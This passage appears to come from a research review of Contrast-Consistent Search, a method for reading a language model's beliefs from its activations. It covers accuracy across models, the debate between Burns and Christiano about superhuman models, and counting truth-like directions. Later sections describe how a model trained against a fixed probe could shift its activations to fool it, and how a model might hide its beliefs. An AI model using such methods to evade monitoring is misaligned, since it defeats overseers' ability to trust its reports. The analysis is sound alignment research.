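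| Llama-2-7b | 7 | Amazon reviews | 93% | PCA 53% | Schouten and Bloem |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | CommonClaim, default wording | 66% | Zero-shot 72%, supervised 81% | Laurito and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | TruthfulQA | 74.2% | MechELK 82.3% | Park and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | Computer commands, balanced training set | AUROC 0.75 | Easy-to-hard probe 0.67 | Canavan and colleagues |
| T5 | 11 | Ten datasets | 71.5% | Zero-shot 58.8%, supervised 84.6% | Burns and colleagues |
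| UnifiedQA | 11 | Ten datasets | 82.1% | Zero-shot 80.4%, supervised 89.8% | Burns and colleagues |
| T0 | 11 | Ten datasets | 77.6% | Zero-shot 90.5%, supervised 90.5% | Burns and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | TruthfulQA | 75.9% | Untrained 60.2%, supervised 97.9% | *CCS on compound sentences* |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | TruthfulQA | 75.9% | Untrained 65.4%, supervised 97.7% | *CCS on compound sentences* |
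| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | Computer commands, at least 99% safe in training | AUROC at most 0.75 | Easy-to-hard probe 0.87 | Canavan and colleagues |

The results in the CCS column neither rise nor fall steadily, and most neighbouring rows are for different tasks. Rows that share a task don't show a consistent trend either. On the ten original datasets, results at 11 billion parameters vary as much as one would expect from a change in size. Larger models did better on harmful statements, while the 8B and 70B results on TruthfulQA are nearly equal.

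Greater scale could also either help or hurt CCS. A larger model may represent truth more clearly, which would help, but it may also represent other things more clearly, such as what a person in the prompt believes. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted an opinion into the prompt, CCS followed it more readily on Chinchilla-70B than in a later replication on the much smaller Mistral-7B.

The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters, so we don't know how CCS behaves above that size. Between 12 and 70 billion, almost the only evidence comes from Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on LLaMA 30b, in which CCS failed to generalise. CCS needs a model's activations, so researchers outside a company can test it only on models whose weights the company has released.

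### Is CCS weak on autoregressive models?

Burns's remark that CCS seemed less consistent on autoregressive models is based on GPT-J, where CCS scored 61.7%. If the weakness applied to all autoregressive models, it would matter more than model size, since current chat models are autoregressive.

Part of the low score reflects GPT-J itself, which had the lowest zero-shot accuracy and the lowest supervised probe accuracy of the six models. CCS closed 26% of the gap between the two, slightly more than the 22% it closed on DeBERTa and the 18% on UnifiedQA. CCS did worse when measured from chance, achieving 42% of the supervised probe's improvement over 50% accuracy, compared with 81% on UnifiedQA. But the figure was 41% for RoBERTa, an encoder-only model, so CCS can do this poorly on a model that isn't autoregressive.

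The choice of layer seems to be a more specific cause. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger reports that the extra words that made CCS fail on GPT-J's last layer had no effect on UnifiedQA, either at the last layer of its encoder or eight layers earlier. He suggests that an encoder builds up information for the decoder to use, so its last layer should contain a lot of it. A simple remedy for autoregressive models is to use middle layers, but this wouldn't fix everything, because GPT-J's middle layers did only slightly better than its last one when no extra words followed the answer.

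Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models, and improved its performance by replicating earlier work by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen. They also studied the effect of putting several worked examples in the prompt. The improvement suggests that at least some of the weakness came from how people had applied CCS.

CCS has had mixed results on later autoregressive models. On Llama-2-7b, which is about the same size as GPT-J, Schouten and Bloem obtained median accuracies above 90% on several datasets but only 55% on COPA. CCS also worked well on GPT-J for film reviews, so some of the apparent progress since 2022 may come from testing on easier questions. The later results show that CCS doesn't generally fail on autoregressive models, but they don't show that it works as consistently on them as on UnifiedQA.

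### Does the advantage shrink as models answer better?

CCS is most useful where it is right and the model's own answer is wrong. If larger models answer more questions correctly, there will be fewer such cases.

T5 and UnifiedQA provide the clearest example, because UnifiedQA is a version of T5 with further training on question answering. This training raised calibrated zero-shot accuracy by 21.6 points, from 58.8% to 80.4%, but raised CCS accuracy by only 10.6 points, so the advantage of CCS fell from 12.7 points to 1.7. CCS had less room to improve on zero-shot accuracy in UnifiedQA, where the supervised ceiling was 9.4 points higher, compared with 25.8 in T5. Even so, CCS closed only 18% of that gap in UnifiedQA, compared with 49% in T5.

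The pattern across all the original models is weaker. In a straight line fitted to the five models other than T0, the advantage falls by about 0.26 points for each extra point of zero-shot accuracy. Some decline is expected because the advantage is CCS accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy, so it would fall by a full point if the two accuracies were unrelated. The smaller decline means that CCS accuracy tended to rise with zero-shot accuracy, but more slowly. Five models are too few to say much more, and RoBERTa doesn't fit the pattern, since its zero-shot accuracy was poor and CCS did even worse.

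A stronger comparison would also include an early-exit baseline, which tests what the model would have answered at an earlier layer. It applies the model's final output step to that layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. If this baseline were as accurate as CCS, CCS's advantage would come from reading an earlier layer and not from the CCS loss. Bashkansky and colleagues added such baselines to the original experiments to identify where CCS adds value.

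All of this assumes that a model's answers improve as its knowledge does. CCS is meant for cases where they don't, for example because training rewards answers that merely look right. The Quirky Models imitate this, because they are trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes however much they know. A more capable model then has more knowledge that doesn't show in its output, and probes in general did recover a larger share of the gap on more capable models. In such cases CCS's advantage could grow with size, even if it shrinks on ordinary benchmarks.

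CCS could also be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose CCS and the model are each 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of the questions, and those disagreements will include nine out of ten of the model's mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, they will never disagree, and CCS will reveal none of them. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so a test of CCS at different model sizes should also report how often it is right on the questions the model gets wrong.

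## Why might CCS fail on models that know more than people?

Every accuracy figure for CCS comes from questions with known answers. For a model that knows more than people do, the case for CCS depends on what the model would represent and whether an unsupervised method could find it. Soon after publishing the method, Burns discussed this by imagining GPT-n, a much larger future version of GPT-3, trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it predicted future articles very well, it would have knowledge that no person has, and he knew of no method for recovering it.

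He thought CCS in its original form was unlikely to find what GPT-n believes, for three reasons:

- CCS is not reliable enough.
- GPT-n might know something without working out whether a sentence about it is true.
- GPT-n would probably also represent what a person would say, and CCS might find that instead.

Burns worried least about reliability, because he saw CCS as a prototype that further experiments would improve. Later changes have only partly improved its reliability, so he was probably too optimistic. Even a perfectly reliable search would face the other two problems, which he considered more serious but expected to be solvable.

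He also guessed that current models represent only one truth-like feature, roughly "what a human would say is true". A feature is truth-like if it takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. If his guess is right, CCS has succeeded so far by finding the feature it would have to avoid in GPT-n. In that case, its benchmark results show that it can find a truth-like feature, but not that it can pick the right one from several.

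### Would the model work out whether a sentence is true?

Burns illustrated the problem with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games better than people do. MuZero has superhuman concepts, but they have no connection to language. A future GPT model might likewise have superhuman knowledge that it doesn't apply to the sentences it reads.

He argued that GPT-n would represent whether those sentences are true. If a prompt contains very hard questions that GPT-n can answer but people can't, each followed by its correct answer, a good text predictor should continue the pattern by answering the next hard question correctly. To detect the pattern, it has to register that the earlier answers were true, so training would favour representing truth, as with the accurate textbook.

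Nobody could write this prompt, because it requires answers that nobody has. Burns meant it as a thought experiment about what the model would represent. In practice, he suggested a prompt that would lead GPT-n to assign some probability to the text having a truthful, superhuman author. He also thought that getting a model to represent whether a statement is true would be much easier than getting it to output the answer, and CCS needs only the representation.

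One commenter asked why a model would represent truth at all, instead of what the most accurate human authors would write. Burns agreed that models would likely represent the latter by default in many settings, but thought that representing truth would improve predictions in at least some. Another commenter, replying to the Google DeepMind researchers who tested CCS, argued that a model trained only to predict human text only simulates people, so it has no secret knowledge to find, and the nearest thing would be an average of human opinion.

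Some human text depends on facts its authors did not know in advance. An election report depends on how people voted, and a table of measurements depends on what happened in the laboratory. A model that predicted such passages before the event would need information that no author had. However, it might use this information only to predict those passages, without judging whether every related sentence is true.

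Neither side needs to settle whether language models have beliefs in the full human sense. Levinstein and Herrmann reject recent arguments that models can't have beliefs, and treat the question as an empirical one. Burns cares mainly about the practical question of whether people could safely act as though the answers were true.

### Is truth simpler to read than a good imitation of it?

Christiano accepted that GPT-n would continue a list of correct answers, and that it would represent truth in some sense. He was less sure that the representation would be simple. If a model understands something that people don't, there is no obvious reason why it would store that knowledge in the terms of a human language.

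Suppose GPT-n predicts how a new alloy will behave using quantities that have no names in English. To judge the sentence "This alloy is safe for aircraft", it would have to translate those quantities into what people mean by "safe", which might take a long computation. The network already has to compute whichever answer training rewards, so that answer may be easier to read from its activations. Christiano therefore saw the main question as whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimises the loss", and he did not find Burns's argument on this very convincing.

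Burns replied that future models might represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment, which is also an abstract property that a linear probe can detect. He asked Christiano what made the two cases different. One possible difference is that people express sentiment throughout the training text, but hardly any of that text states facts that no person knows. A model therefore gets much more training in connecting words with sentiment than in connecting them with such facts.

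CCS could also use a more flexible probe. Burns reported that a small neural network performed similarly to a linear probe in preliminary experiments, but less reliably. A flexible probe could decode a more complicated representation of truth, but also more complicated imitations of it.

Christiano thinks simplicity matters more than the absence of labels. If a linear probe can read the truth, answering honestly is simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and a supervised probe should find the honest answer too. Burns replied that he hoped to rely on more than simplicity by combining enough unsupervised properties that only the truth would satisfy them all.

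Christiano wanted to know whether these methods work on models that never learned from human sentences, such as Go programs, and Burns said he was working on this kind of test. A Go program would be a useful test because it can judge positions better than any person but has no human statements to imitate. Experimenters could also check many of its judgements by playing out the game.

### How many truth-like features would there be?

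Even if GPT-n represents truth simply, CCS has to distinguish it from other truth-like features. Burns proposed to do this in four steps, each depending on an assumption:

1. GPT-n consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. A modified CCS can list them all, for example by finding one and then searching for others that are uncorrelated with it.
3. One of them is what GPT-n believes.
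4. A little extra information is enough to identify that one.

Burns measured the extra information in bits. Each bit is the answer to one yes-no question, so *k* bits can select one of 2*ᵏ* candidates. He usually imagined needing one to three bits, enough for two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024, would probably make little difference.

The first step depends on which features are useful for the model to represent. When GPT-n processes an arbitrary answer, it may be useful for the model to represent whether the answer is true and whether a person would think so. Representing whether Bill Gates would think so is unlikely to help unless the prompt mentions him.

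Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and which superstitions people hold. A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions, so a shortage of dimensions need not keep the number of features small.

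Their experiments with a character called Alice don't settle the dispute, because the prompts described her opinions, and Burns had made an exception for people mentioned in the prompt. In a closer test, which they left out of the paper, they wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS would find those beliefs. It mostly produced inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They suggested several explanations, including that there was a bug, that the model was too weak to detect the pattern, and that their hypothesis was wrong. Most of them still thought the hypothesis was 90–95% likely to be right, and one put it at 75%, somewhat lower than before the experiment. These estimates rest mainly on their theoretical argument, since the experiment gave the hypothesis little support.

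One way to reduce the number of candidates would be to vary the prompt and keep the feature that appears every time. This would work if the model's own knowledge appears in every context while other people's beliefs appear only when the prompt calls for them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* gives some support for this, since its probes found knowledge that persisted in contexts where the model had been trained to output something else. But those models only had to switch between correct answers and one kind of mistake. The Google DeepMind researchers suspect that more capable models' own knowledge may not appear under every prompt.

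### Counting directions

A commenter on Burns's proposal argued that the number of truth-like directions could be exponential in the width of the activations. The argument uses a model that gives each fact its own dimension and represents the negation of a fact by the opposite vector. With three dimensions, it could represent three statements like this:

| Statement | Vector | Vector of its negation |
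|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Sharks are mammals | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Dolphins are mammals | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |

Take any direction whose three components are each 1 or −1. It gives every statement a score of 1 or −1, and gives the negation the opposite score. There are eight such directions, including these:

| Direction | Cats | Sharks | Dolphins | Whose answers are these? |
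|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1) | true | false | true | Someone who knows the facts |
| (1, −1, −1) | true | false | false | Someone who thinks dolphins are fish |
| (−1, −1, 1) | false | false | true | Probably nobody |
| (1, 1, 1) | true | true | true | Someone who thinks all three are mammals |

If θ is long enough, all of these directions except (1, 1, 1) and its reverse can have a CCS loss close to zero. Centring rules out those two because they give every statement the same answer.

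With *d* dimensions, there are 2*ᵈ* of these directions before centring. A hundred dimensions are enough for about 10³⁰.

The critic thought a real network was more likely to have a direction for a whole group of facts, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, than to store each fact separately. If truth later became useful to the network, it could represent truth by combining these groups instead of building something new. Truth would then be one of exponentially many combinations, and nothing in the loss would single it out.

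In the simplest version, one reliable label per group would be enough to choose the right combination, so a hundred groups would need only a hundred labels. The critic agreed that extra information might make the approach work, even if it took thousands of bits. But people couldn't label a group if they couldn't check any of its facts.

Another commenter replied that a model can't have exponentially many features, because the number it can compute is limited by its number of parameters. Assuming that the best depth grows only with the logarithm of the width, this limit grows roughly as *d*² log *d*. For a width of 4,096, ignoring constant factors, that gives

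4,096² × log₂ 4,096 = 16.8 million × 12 ≈ 200 million

Choosing one of 200 million features takes about 28 bits, compared with 4,096 bits for choosing one of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ directions. That 28 is still more than Burns's ten bits, but most of the 200 million features would not be truth-like.

The two commenters used "feature" differently. The commenter who replied counted things a network computes, whereas the critic counted every direction with a low CCS loss. The critic's count is the relevant one here, because the CCS probe can use any direction. Restricting the search to features the model computes might improve the method, but the critic didn't know how to do that.

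Neither count shows which direction CCS would choose, because that depends largely on how prominent each direction is. In the three-statement example, truth has no direction of its own that stands out from the others, but in a real model it might.

The critic also suggested that people could avoid choosing between probes by rejecting an action if any sufficiently consistent probe rates it differently from obviously good actions. As long as one of the probes tracks what the model believes, this rule would reject every action the model believes is bad, though it would also reject some good ones. But if all the directions in the example counted, the rule would reject almost every action. People would need another criterion, such as prominence, to exclude arbitrary directions without also excluding the direction for truth.

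### Would a probe for human belief be unsure?

Burns proposed a test for the case where only two candidates remain, "what a human would say" and "what GPT-n believes". On questions that GPT-n can answer but people can't, the first should give about 50% and the second should give a confident answer. This difference would identify the model's belief without any labels.

In principle, the CCS loss could apply the test automatically. Suppose half of the training questions are ones people can answer, and the other half are ones only GPT-n can answer. The table gives each candidate's probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts:

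| Candidate | Questions people can answer | Questions only GPT-n can answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a human would say | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.126 |
| What GPT-n believes | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The confidence term penalises answers of 50%, so training would favour the model's belief.

This works only if the probe's probabilities reflect how certain each candidate is, and they may not. A longer θ can make a weak opinion look like a confident one. If "what a human would say" leans slightly towards "Yes", with a score of 0.2, making θ twenty times longer raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98. In the 2026 test that mixed maths problems with political opinions, CCS didn't reliably give middling scores to statements with no correct answer. GPT-n might also be unsure of the answer, in which case the test would reveal nothing.

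One commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, especially when someone is deceiving them or when they have overlooked a subtle fact. Burns replied that the experimenter can choose questions on which people have no real opinion, and the commenter agreed that the strategy might then work. But this reply covers only human beliefs, and the Google DeepMind researchers point out that GPT-n might also simulate entities that aren't human. A superhuman system with bad aims would probably have a good model of a similar system with good aims. It might also imagine a near-copy of itself that is wrong about one claim, to work out what would follow if the claim were false. Both simulated systems would have confident opinions on questions that are beyond people.

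Burns had considered one such case, in which GPT-n also represents what a misaligned AI system would say. If people had both sets of answers without knowing which was which, the disagreements between them would show which questions the misaligned system lies about. Burns argued that lying takes deliberate effort, so the activations involved in simulating the liar should predict those disagreements better than those involved in simulating the honest system. This requires separating two simulations that run in the same network. It also wouldn't help with the near-copy, which is mistaken but not lying.

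Another suggestion was to test more rules of logic. For example, a probe that rates "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also rate "Q" as true. The commenter who suggested this expected GPT-n's own beliefs to pass more often than simulated ones, because it would spend less computation on making an imaginary world coherent. People similarly find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to maintain an elaborate lie. However, the Google DeepMind researchers doubt that even a superintelligent system would have mostly coherent beliefs, since working out fully consistent probabilities takes an enormous amount of computation. A simulated expert with beliefs on only a few subjects might be more consistent than the model itself.

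### Training a model against the probe

Burns's method relies on regularities that trained networks happen to have. One commenter objected that such a method would probably fail if people trained a model to satisfy the probe, or if the model learned to manipulate its own activations. The commenter considered the first case more important.

If developers reward a model whenever a fixed CCS probe gives its answer a high probability, training could teach the model to shift its activations along θ instead of answering correctly. The probe's score depends on θ · φ, so adding the vector *c*θ/‖θ‖² to the activations raises the score by exactly *c*, whatever the text means. For example, if θ has a length of 2.5, moving the activations 1.6 units along it raises a false answer's score from −2 to 2, and its probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

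Optimisation can cause trouble even without changing the model. Suppose one answer in a thousand is false but gets a higher score than any true answer. A single answer has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. If developers generate a thousand answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that they keep a false one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Burns agreed that his proposal wouldn't withstand this kind of pressure, but this didn't bother him much. He thought reading a model's beliefs without optimising against the probe was a natural part of the larger problem and captured much of its difficulty. A solution could provide something like a trustworthy superhuman oracle, a system that only answers questions, and people could use it to develop more robust methods.

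This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a tool for checking answers, but it doesn't cover every use Burns had in mind. He also suggested generating text and filtering it with CCS, or training a model to write text that people find useful and CCS rates as correct. The commenter concluded only that a fragile method can still be a useful test of other techniques, as long as nobody optimises against it too hard.

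A model that hides its beliefs is a harder case, which Burns set aside by assuming that GPT-n doesn't try to obscure its representations. He expected a lying model's activations to contain some sign of the lie, though detecting it might take a small neural network instead of a linear probe. Another commenter worried that a model that knew people were testing it might represent only what a human would believe, so no probe could find the model's own beliefs.

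### How confident were the two sides?

The researchers gave probabilities for different claims:

| Who | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | GPT-n will represent the truth of superhuman statements much as current models represent truth-like features, or will do so after an easy change | 75–80% |
| Christiano | Reporting the truth will be simpler to decode than giving the answer that minimises the loss, at least for some time past human level | Better than even |
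| Five of the Google DeepMind researchers | CCS is unlikely to help directly in carrying out alignment strategies | Over 95% |
| The same five researchers | Unsupervised methods based on consistency won't help directly either | 70% |

Most of Burns's probability came from cases where an easy change, such as a better prompt or an adjustment to training, was made, so he was much less sure that GPT-n would represent truth in this way by default. He guessed that Christiano's figure might be about 60%, so their estimates may not have differed much.

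Burns and Christiano estimated the chance that there would be something for a probe to find, while the Google DeepMind researchers estimated the chance that particular methods would help, so someone could accept both Burns's figure and theirs. If consistency-based methods can help only when a model represents truth the way Burns describes, a 75–80% chance of that representation and a 30% chance that the methods help imply a chance of about 38–40% that they help when the representation exists. The same calculation for CCS itself gives less than 7%.

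The Google DeepMind researchers listed three results that would make them substantially more optimistic:

- evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of those it simulates
- an unsupervised loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

In a talk about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues suggested pursuing the first of these through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. If truth has a different structure from other features, researchers might recognise it without relying on consistency.

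Burns has continued to work on unsupervised methods, including ICM, which uses a model's outputs instead of its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports that a chat assistant trained with ICM from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5 outperformed one trained in a similar way with human supervision. People can judge much of what a chat assistant does, so this is evidence that unsupervised training can replace human labels where people could have supplied them. Burns left open whether unsupervised training can also find answers that people could not.
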